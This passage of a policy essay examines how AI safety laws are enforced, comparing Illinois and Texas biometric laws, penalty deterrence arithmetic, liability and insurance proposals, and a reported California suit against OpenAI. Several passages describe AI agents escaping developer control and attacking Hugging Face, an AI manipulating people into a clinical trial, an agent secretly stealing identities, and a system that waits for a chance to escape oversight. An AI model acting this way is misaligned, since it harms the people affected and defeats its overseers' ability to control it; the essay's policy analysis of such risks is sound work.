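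Arbitration clauses are harder to get around. Many companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. California's courts used to refuse to enforce many such clauses, but in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule. State legislators therefore can't protect class actions just by banning the clauses. If the clinics were Corvid's customers, they might have signed away their right to bring a class action. Their patients could still bring one, and an attorney general could still sue, because neither agreed to Corvid's terms.

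### The same duties in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas come close to a natural experiment on private enforcement. Both states require a company to tell people and get their consent before capturing their fingerprints or face geometry, restrict what it can do with the data, and require it to destroy the data eventually. *Rip Van Wrinkle*, a 2022 comparison of the two laws by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that the Illinois law, BIPA, requires somewhat more, including a statement of why the company wants the data and how long it will keep it. The main difference is that individuals can sue under BIPA, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, known as CUBI (for "Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier").

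Texas legislators first passed CUBI in 2001, which is the date Perkins Coie gives. Other accounts date it to 2009, apparently because a reorganisation of the state's business code moved the provision to its present section that year. BIPA dates from 2008, so CUBI is the older law only if one counts from 2001.

According to Perkins Coie, lawyers filed more than 1,400 proposed class actions under BIPA in the five years to early 2022, against defendants ranging from family shops to multinationals. In Texas, the attorney general first brought a case under CUBI in February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested whom to tag. Facebook users in Illinois had sued over the same feature seven years earlier.

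| | Illinois (BIPA) | Texas (CUBI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | Only the attorney general |
| **Sum per violation** | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 |
| **First suit over Facebook's photo tagging** | 2015 | 2022 |
| **Settlement** | $650 million, approved in 2021 | $1.4 billion, announced in 2024 |
| **Who received the money** | Users who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state |

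Facebook announced in November 2021, after the Illinois settlement and before the Texas suit, that it would shut down its face recognition feature and delete more than a billion face templates. The Texas suit can't have caused that decision, and the Illinois settlement may not have been decisive either, because Facebook gave public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons.

When the Texas attorney general did act, the state's settlement with Meta was larger than the Illinois users' settlement, though somewhat smaller per resident (about $45, compared with about $51 in Illinois). In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas another $1.375 billion. The two Texas settlements total almost $2.8 billion, but not all of that is due to CUBI, because the Google settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

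The comparison is good evidence that a law with a single enforcer can go unused for two decades while companies openly do what it restricts. Facebook's tagging was public, and the possible penalty was $25,000 per face. Private suits may also have prompted the public enforcer to act. As Perkins Coie observes, Paxton's allegations closely resembled those Facebook had already settled in Illinois, where private lawyers had shown that the claim was worth a great deal.

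A private right of action doesn't prevent dormancy by itself, however. Lawyers filed hardly any BIPA suits before 2015, and according to figures Goldberg and Hansen cite, there were nine BIPA cases in Illinois in the year before *Rosenbach*, 134 in the following year and more than 200 in the year after that. (Perkins Coie's count is much larger, presumably because it covers more courts.) The text of the statute was the same throughout, but the state's highest court had removed the need to show an injury, so everyone who had clocked in with a fingerprint without signing a form became a possible plaintiff.

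Texas's inaction does not prove capture either. Capture requires that the industry's influence caused the inaction, and there are simpler explanations. Few companies collected fingerprints or face scans in 2001. Successive attorneys general may have had no complaints to act on, or too few lawyers, and Texas hired private firms to help with the Meta case. Politics probably explains part of the timing as well, since Paxton had made a campaign of fighting "Big Tech" and had four other suits pending against technology companies. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of capture, such as letters from companies asking the office not to enforce CUBI, or a staff recommendation to sue that a superior rejected after meeting with the companies.

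The backstop argument does not depend much on why a law goes unenforced. An unenforced law protects nobody, and private suits can help with neglect as well as with capture. But two states are a small sample, and Illinois and Texas differ in more than who can sue. A Texas law with a private right of action might still have produced far fewer cases than BIPA, because Texas judges would have required each plaintiff to show an injury.

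### The case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen wrote their paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank with ties to the Democratic Party. Both work at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They think private lawsuits should compensate people who have been hurt, and that the state should do the rest.

Critics of private rights of action mainly object that private lawyers choose cases for profit. They say a lawyer looks for a small, widespread error, multiplies the number of violations by a fixed sum in damages, recruits a few plaintiffs and waits for a settlement offer. In California in the 1990s and early 2000s, lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate", travel agents for leaving licence numbers off their websites, and nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers. California's voters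 ended much of this in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition law to have lost money or property.

Small firms are especially vulnerable to private lawsuits because they can't afford to fight them. One woman filed more than 600 suits over five years against hotels whose websites lacked information for disabled guests, although she had no plans to stay at them. Vermont's governor cited fear among small businesses as one reason for vetoing a privacy bill in 2024, even though its private right of action covered only data brokers and companies with data on at least 100,000 residents.

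Goldberg and Hansen also argue that the settlements do little for the plaintiffs. They cite a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, which found that plaintiffs in BIPA class actions received an average of $506, while the lawyers received $11.5 million. This compares one plaintiff's payment with the lawyers' fee for a whole case. If the lawyers took a third, their $11.5 million came from a fund of about $34.5 million, and the remaining $23 million would pay $506 each to about 45,000 people. The fee is still large, but $506 isn't obviously a bad result for someone whose only loss was not being asked to sign a consent form. In the Facebook case, nearly 1.6 million people received at least $345 each.

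More seriously, a class settlement also binds members who were badly hurt, unless they opt out. A patient whose surgery the worm delayed might overlook an email about Corvid's settlement, get $300 and lose the right to sue for the delay. Judges can prevent this by requiring a settlement to exclude such claims.

Officials, by contrast, can investigate before they sue and can let off a company that acted in good faith. Goldberg and Hansen think this especially matters for AI, because an error may be due to the developer, the business that deployed the model or the user. In 2021 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that 75% of the companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law had corrected the violation within the time the law allowed. Those companies avoided a trial, and their customers benefited immediately.

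### White Castle and the 2024 amendment

The critics' best example comes from the Illinois courts. The fast-food chain White Castle had its workers scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips and use its computers. A manager, Latrina Cothron, sued, alleging that the company had done this for years without the consent BIPA requires. White Castle argued that it could have broken the law only once per worker, at the first scan. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that every scan was a new violation.

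White Castle estimated that it might owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. At $1,000 a violation, that is about 1,800 scans per worker. The majority accepted that such a sum could be ruinous, but found the statute's wording clear. It noted that judges seemed to have discretion to award less, and suggested that the legislature review the law.

Legislators amended the act in August 2024 so that a company that collects the same person's fingerprint repeatedly by the same method owes that person damages only once. For 9,500 workers at $1,000 each, the maximum is $9.5 million, close to the roughly $9.4 million for which White Castle settled. The amendment kept the private right of action, the fixed sums, the lawyers' fees and the rule from *Rosenbach*. Its drawback is that after the first unlawful scan, the company owes no further damages for scanning the same worker by the same method, though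 a judge can still order it to stop.

The episode is a warning about drafting more than about who may sue. An attorney general who counted every scan as a separate violation, at CUBI's $25,000 each, could have sought far more than $17 billion. The danger is greater with private plaintiffs because they have less reason to hold back, and a company facing even a small chance of ruin may settle a weak case. An AI statute could avoid the problem by defining a single violation, for example as one missing test for one model.

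### How far better drafting can answer the critics

Legislators can address the complaint about ruinous total damages with a cap like the one in Illinois, and the complaint about small firms with a size threshold. The heavier duties in New York's RAISE Act apply only above a revenue threshold, so a private right of action attached to them would never reach a small business such as a nail salon.

Cure periods are a common compromise. The plaintiff has to notify the company and wait, perhaps for thirty days, and can't sue for damages if the company fixes the violation in that time. This works well for a missing website notice but badly for a skipped safety test, because a developer could release its model untested and run the test only if someone noticed and sent a letter. A cure period for AI would have to exclude violations the company knew about, or apply only before release.

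Private settlements have changed some companies' practices. To settle a BIPA suit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition built on photographs from the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. Many employers with fingerprint clocks made the modest change of adding a consent form, which is what the law required.

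As Becker and Stigler argued, profit can usefully motivate enforcement where officials have no motive to act. But it draws lawyers to violations that are easy to prove and affect many people, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. A law firm choosing between a missing disclosure on a chatbot with 50 million users and a badly designed test for biological weapons will probably sue over the disclosure. This objection is harder to address through statutory drafting than the others, unless the statute allows private suits only over the duties that matter most.

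### Private suits in AI law

The Trump administration favors liability for AI over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are still few precedents, including on how to divide the blame between developers and users.

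California's governor signed an AI bill with a private right of action, SB 243, in the same month that Goldberg and Hansen wrote that such state bills had failed. The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must maintain a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, plus lawyers' fees.

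SB 243 includes most of what a private suit needs, but its "injury in fact" requirement rules out the kind of case that *Rosenbach* allowed. A parent who notices that an operator has no procedure for suicidal users can't sue until someone has been hurt as a result.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots testified at a hearing. The bill, *S. 2937* (2025), would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue in federal court, and the court could award lawyers' fees. Plaintiffs would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That would help plaintiffs like Corvid's clinics, which might take a year to trace the worm to a model.

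Two other provisions of the bill could address weaknesses in state law. One would make terms of use unenforceable if they waive a user's rights or rule out a court or procedure. State legislators, unlike Congress, can't do this to arbitration clauses. The other would treat a product that violates a safety statute as defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses. If a court counted the RAISE Act as such a statute, a developer's failure to run a test it had promised could help a victim win a lawsuit, even though the RAISE Act creates no private right of action.

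But the plaintiff has to show that the defect caused harm, and the bill offers private plaintiffs no fixed sum. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties. The supporters listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* include child safety groups and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more litigation.

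Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Whether to go that far is a core dispute over AI liability, according to Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). A rival bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

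Under strict liability of the kind Trahan proposes, victims would not have to argue about what a careful developer does, and they would have much less searching to do in Corvid's test logs. They would still have to show that the model caused their loss. Courts can already hear some such cases without a new statute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead.

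### Finding a plaintiff before the harm

SB 243, the AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM draft all rely on lawsuits by people who have been hurt. A company that secretly skips a test for catastrophic risk may hurt nobody for years, and then hurt thousands of people at once. Until then, private plaintiffs don't know that the company skipped the test, and they have no injury, so they can't sue in federal court. They also lack the kind of personal stake that BIPA creates, because a fingerprint belongs to a particular person, whereas a developer owes a testing duty to the public in general.

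A state can solve the first two problems by letting anyone sue in its own courts. California's Proposition 65 allows this for products that contain certain toxic chemicals but carry no warning label. Any person can sue after giving officials sixty days' notice, and keeps a quarter of any penalty. Critics complain about bounty hunters and about warning labels on nearly everything, but plaintiffs do find violations, because they can buy a product and send it to a laboratory. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally, and they can't tell from a released model which tests the company ran on it.

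Employees can. The federal False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against fraudulent suppliers to the Union army, pays people with inside knowledge to sue on the government's behalf. A case runs as follows:

1. An informer, often an employee, files a complaint in secret and gives the Justice Department the evidence.
2. The department has at least sixty days to investigate, and usually asks for more.
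3. If it takes over the case and wins, the informer gets 15% to 25% of the money. If it declines, the informer can go on alone and keep 25% to 30%.
4. The defendant pays up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

In the year to September 2024, informers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act. Suits brought by informers accounted for about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the act that year.

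The informer can sue without having been injured because, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the government has been injured and has assigned part of its claim to the informer. That reasoning fits most easily where the government has lost money, and it less clearly supports a federal law that lets informers sue over a skipped safety test. A state could avoid the problem by having such cases heard in its own courts, if those courts don't require an injury.

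The act already covers some hidden safety failures. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled the government about whether it met the security requirements in its federal contracts. The Justice Department declined to take over the case, so Markus continued alone. In 2022 the company settled for $9 million, of which he received $2.61 million. If Corvid sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the required test, one of its engineers could bring a similar suit, but not if Corvid sold only to private customers.

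A state legislature could fill that gap by letting informers sue for the civil penalty when a developer breaks its testing duty. This would also make it harder for Corvid to buy the silence of the engineers who know about the skipped test. Under the False Claims Act, the first informer to file generally blocks later suits based on the same facts, so each engineer has a reason to file first. Courts often refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements that would stop an employee from reporting fraud to the government.

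Protection from retaliation is a weaker measure that legislators have found easier to accept. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make the leading state protections national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Such laws help an employee who has already decided to speak, but they don't pay for a lawyer to pursue the company if the officials who receive the report do nothing.

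Informer suits have the faults of other suits for profit, and the government can also have them dismissed, which weakens them as a backstop. The Justice Department can take over a case and ask the judge to dismiss it over the informer's objection, and the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) that judges should nearly always agree. A captured official could use the same power to protect Corvid. Legislators could limit that power by requiring the official to give public reasons and the judge to find that dismissal serves the purpose of the statute. Even without a dismissal, informers usually do much worse alone, and in most years the great majority of the money recovered comes from cases that the department has joined.

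The size of the reward matters too. An informer who got 30% of New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would receive $300,000 before legal fees. A senior researcher at a frontier lab may earn more than that in a year, and would probably never work at one again after informing.

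## Statutory penalties and whether they are large enough

New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is too small to attract many informers, and it may also be too small to deter developers. The fifth premise of the backstop argument is that penalties are large enough to change what developers do. A developer that saves more by breaking the law than it expects to pay in penalties has no financial reason to comply, however many people can sue.

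### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and p is the probability that someone catches it and makes it pay a fine of F. The company expects to pay p × F, and this has to exceed the gain:

p × F > G

The fine therefore has to be at least G / p, where G is the gain from the violation and p is the probability of paying the fine. If Corvid saves $50 million by skipping a test programme and has a 25% chance of paying, the fine must be at least $200 million.

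Suppose there is a one in two chance that an outsider learns about the skipped tests, a two in three chance that somebody with the power to sue then does so, and a three in four chance that the case succeeds. Corvid's chance of paying is then 25%. Capture lowers the chance of a suit. If the only enforcer is a friendly official who sues in one case out of fifteen, Corvid's chance of paying falls to 2.5% and the fine has to be $2 billion. A fine that large would also give Corvid a strong reason to fight the law itself, so it is usually better to make suits more likely, as private rights of action are meant to do.

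The gain from skipping the tests can easily exceed their cost. If skipping them lets Corvid launch a month early and earn another $100 million, the fine has to be $600 million. Courts are also slow. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine that Corvid pays five years after the saving has to be about $322 million to deter it as much as an immediate fine of $200 million.

On the other hand, a fine is rarely the only cost of getting caught. Corvid might lose customers, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages to victims add to the expected cost of breaking a safety rule. If Corvid expects to lose $80 million in business when the story comes out, a fine of $120 million is enough. But legislators can't count on that, because many customers may not care whether Corvid tested its model for help with biological weapons.

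Economists often recommend basing fines on the harm from a violation rather than the gain, so that a company can still break a rule when the benefit exceeds the damage. Either method leads to a fine far above $1 million for skipping a test meant to prevent dozens of deaths.

### What California and New York can collect

California's SB 53 and the final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* punish nearly the same failures:

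| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can face the main penalties** | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Duties behind the penalties** | Publish a risk framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, report critical incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | Usually 15 days | Usually 72 hours |
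| **Who can enforce them** | The attorney general | The attorney general; a state office can fine companies over registration |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| **Private suits** | None over the safety duties, but employees can sue over retaliation | None created by the act |

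If Corvid has a 25% chance of paying, a $1 million maximum penalty deters it only from violations that gain it less than $250,000. The $3 million maximum raises that threshold to $750,000. Even for the smallest company that the main penalties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

A court would have to find 200 violations under SB 53, or 68 under the RAISE Act, to reach $200 million in penalties. Neither law specifies whether a skipped test programme is one violation, one for each model or one for each missing test. The RAISE Act also leaves unclear whether a "subsequent" violation is any later one or only one that follows a judgment. Judges could impose a serious penalty if they counted violations as the Illinois court did in the White Castle case, but a company's lawyers will argue for one violation.

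New York's act requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a basic report on the model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general can seek the act's penalties only from large developers. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $400 million in revenue could break both duties without facing those penalties.

A penalty set as a percentage would rise as companies grow. If Corvid had worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% would come to $300 million, enough to deter it from skipping the test programme. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

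### How New York's maximum fell by nine-tenths

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 had higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators committed to amend it. The National Law Review explained at the time that the promised amendments included lower penalties. Legislators introduced the amending bill the day before their 2026 session began, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March.

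Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Hochul presented the law as setting a common benchmark with California. A few days before she signed it, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, which may have made a milder law look safer.

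It is hard to see what the public gained from the lower maximum penalty, which matters for whether this was capture under the two-part test from Wei and colleagues. Matching California's duties benefits the public because companies can comply with both laws at once and spend less on lawyers. Matching its penalties doesn't have that benefit, since a company that obeys both laws pays neither penalty. A lower maximum does protect companies from an overzealous attorney general, but the final act already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

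The evidence that the industry influenced the size of the fine is weaker. Pressure on the bill doesn't show that companies asked for a smaller fine, and Hochul may have copied California's figure along with much of the rest of its law. Drafts from the negotiations and company letters about the penalty clause would help clarify this. Even so, this case comes closer to meeting the test for capture than the delay to the EU's AI Act or the agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. If this was capture, the industry captured the governor and legislators, and a private right of action in the same bill would have had to get through the same negotiations.

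The cut weakened deterrence less than its size suggests, because the original penalties were also low. With a 25% chance of paying, a $10 million maximum deters only violations worth less than $2.5 million to the violator. However, reaching $200 million in total penalties would have taken eight violations before the cut, compared with 68 after it, and eight are far easier to prove.

### Harms larger than any company can pay for

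A higher maximum penalty doesn't help if the company can't pay it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds what a court could collect from it.

Suppose Corvid is worth $20 billion, and each year its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. But Corvid can't lose more than $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. If a safeguard that would remove the risk costs $100 million a year, society should want Corvid to buy it, but Corvid has no financial reason to.

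Penalties for skipping tests partly avoid this problem, but only for precautions somebody thought to require. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for what an AI agent does, wants liability to cover the rest.

Part of the proposal is strict liability. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts consider only a narrow question in negligence cases. If someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a court would consider whether Corvid ran the usual safety tests, but not whether anyone should release a model like Corvid's when nobody knows how to make it safe. Under strict liability, Corvid would have to consider that question itself, because it would pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent.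 Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which courts already treat as abnormally dangerous.

Strict liability alone still leaves Corvid judgment-proof. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more damage. The court would make the company pay for that risk too.

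If a catastrophe would cost H, and n near misses happen for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each near miss should be about H / n. For a $10 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 near misses, the damages are $10 billion per near miss, which Corvid could pay. With only ten near misses, they are $1 trillion each, and Corvid is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that regulators may have to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

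Nobody knows what n is for AI, and it may fall as models improve. Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control, and such a system might produce no near misses. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for this, but for now the estimates from Corvid's experts and the plaintiffs' experts could differ by a factor of a thousand.

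American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. That reasoning supports Weil's position, but courts would have to extend it a long way to justify a $10 billion award for a $30 million accident. Punitive damages on that scale would also give companies a very strong incentive to hide near misses.

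Anthropic took a different position on SB 1047 in 2024. It asked California's legislators to remove enforcement that applied before any harm had occurred, and to hold developers liable if a catastrophe occurred and their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil agreed with relying on deterrence, but pointed out that nobody can sue after human extinction or after a catastrophe that stops the courts from working. Best practice may also not be good enough, since Anthropic's own letter described AI safety as a young field whose best practices are still being researched.

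### Frazier's objections and Weil's reply

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier, who criticised an earlier version of the RAISE Act, argued against relying on liability. Judges without technical training could shape the development of AI in ways they didn't intend, while norms about the technology are still forming. State attorneys general may also lack experts, and qualified auditors are scarce. Dozens of different state laws would be hardest on small companies, which can't afford large compliance teams. Frazier also warned of "accountability theatre", where companies produce paperwork rather than safety, and wanted Congress to set uniform rules.

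Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replied a week later that uncertainty is a reason to use liability. Regulators have to decide how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, and experts disagree enormously about the danger. A court can wait until a company causes harm and then make the company pay for it. Weil also shares Shavell's view that liability makes better use of what companies know.

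Weil argued that strict liability doesn't create a patchwork of state rules, because it requires no particular test or form and so gives a developer the same reason to be careful in every state. Weil had helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, of roughly this kind. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model had intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, even if it had been careful. Where a tort depends on a person's state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had the same state of mind the court would infer in a human who acted that way, though the developer could try to rebut this.

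Weil's argument about the patchwork is stronger, provided that states adopt similar strict liability rules. Frazier's complaint about paperwork applies less to liability for harm than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly punish failures to publish, report or follow a document. The objection about judges is harder to dismiss. Even under strict liability, a court has to decide whether the model caused the harm, and punitive damages for near misses would require judges and juries to make a much more difficult technical judgment than most negligence cases do.

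Liability also has limits that Weil acknowledges. Safety research benefits every developer, so each one will tend to spend too little on it even if it expects to pay for its own accidents. And if a company publishes information that lets rivals catch up, and the leading labs then rush out careless products, nobody could plausibly sue the company that published the information.

### Insurers as regulators

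If legislators required Corvid to carry insurance, victims could collect more than Corvid's own assets, and an insurer would have money at stake in Corvid's safety. The insurer might charge Corvid $15 million less if it ran the test programme. That would cut Corvid's gain from skipping the tests from $50 million to $35 million, and reduce the fine needed to deter it from $200 million to $140 million.

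But insurance also makes companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. This is one reason to bar insurers from covering penalties, as California does for those its attorney general wins under the state's unfair competition law.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh moral hazard. They can inspect a company, set its premium according to its risk, require it to follow safety standards and refuse to pay claims if it doesn't. They can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers who underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information.

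The potential benefit of insurance depends on how poor a company's incentives were before it bought a policy. Trout thinks the benefit is greatest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because those people can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Frontier AI has several of the problems that insurers might correct, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that benefits rivals. One developer's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's.

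Trout doesn't expect insurers to correct these problems on their own, since ordinary policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that matter most. Trout recommends a law requiring the few major developers to insure against those risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together (a mutual). The law wouldn't let a developer cover itself through an insurer it alone owned. In a mutual, OpenAI would help pay for a disaster at Google and so would have a reason to care about Google's precautions.

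Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company didn't fund the research. A mutual also has a weakness as a backstop, because the companies it is supposed to regulate would own it, and they might all agree that a certain test was too expensive. Every policy has a limit, so neither Corvid nor its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent damage beyond that limit.

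Nuclear power has had a system like this since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It now works as follows:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.
3. When this money runs out, at roughly $16 billion in total, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

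The shared payments give each operator a reason to care about accidents elsewhere, as a mutual insurer for AI would. But the total is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, because the cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. In nuclear power, the government supplies much of that incentive by licensing and inspecting reactors. Weil also points out that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe. A cap on AI liability would serve the public worse than the nuclear cap does, unless it came with a regulator that could at least stop a dangerous release.

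### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but that law could still matter to the case because a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition.

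The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its monitoring and failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

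OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000. But Californian judges can count violations in other ways. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, they counted roughly 240,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million. Small penalties per violation can therefore add up to more than the state is likely to collect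 under SB 53, if the company made the same misleading statement to enough people. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June over ChatGPT, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Giving up profits doesn't by itself deter a violation, because a company that is caught one time in four keeps them the other three times. But it does reduce the fine needed. If Corvid had to surrender its $50 million gain whenever it was caught, an additional fine of $150 million would deter it as much as a $200 million fine alone.

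The court orders Bonta seeks may matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public, and could punish it for disobeying. But public nuisance cases can be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000 and didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million.

The case shows that a state can act without a federal agency. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued less than seven weeks later. The attorney general also didn't have to wait for a breach of a frontier AI law, because the state could use older laws against misleading the public, which don't depend on whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. Under New York's definition, which closely follows California's, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, or if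 the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It isn't obvious that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

But the complaint also describes how hard it is to investigate a developer from outside. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, a state with fewer lawyers than California might have given up the investigation.

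No court has ruled on these allegations, so nobody can tell yet whether the old statutes reach what a company does in its own tests, how a judge would count the violations, or whether OpenAI would pay enough to change its behaviour. SB 53 was in force when the attack happened, but that doesn't prove its penalties were too small, since OpenAI may have made a mistake that no fine would have prevented. The speed of the case is also a poor guide to the chance of catching a skipped test, because Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems.

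## When liability depends on the agency it is meant to back up

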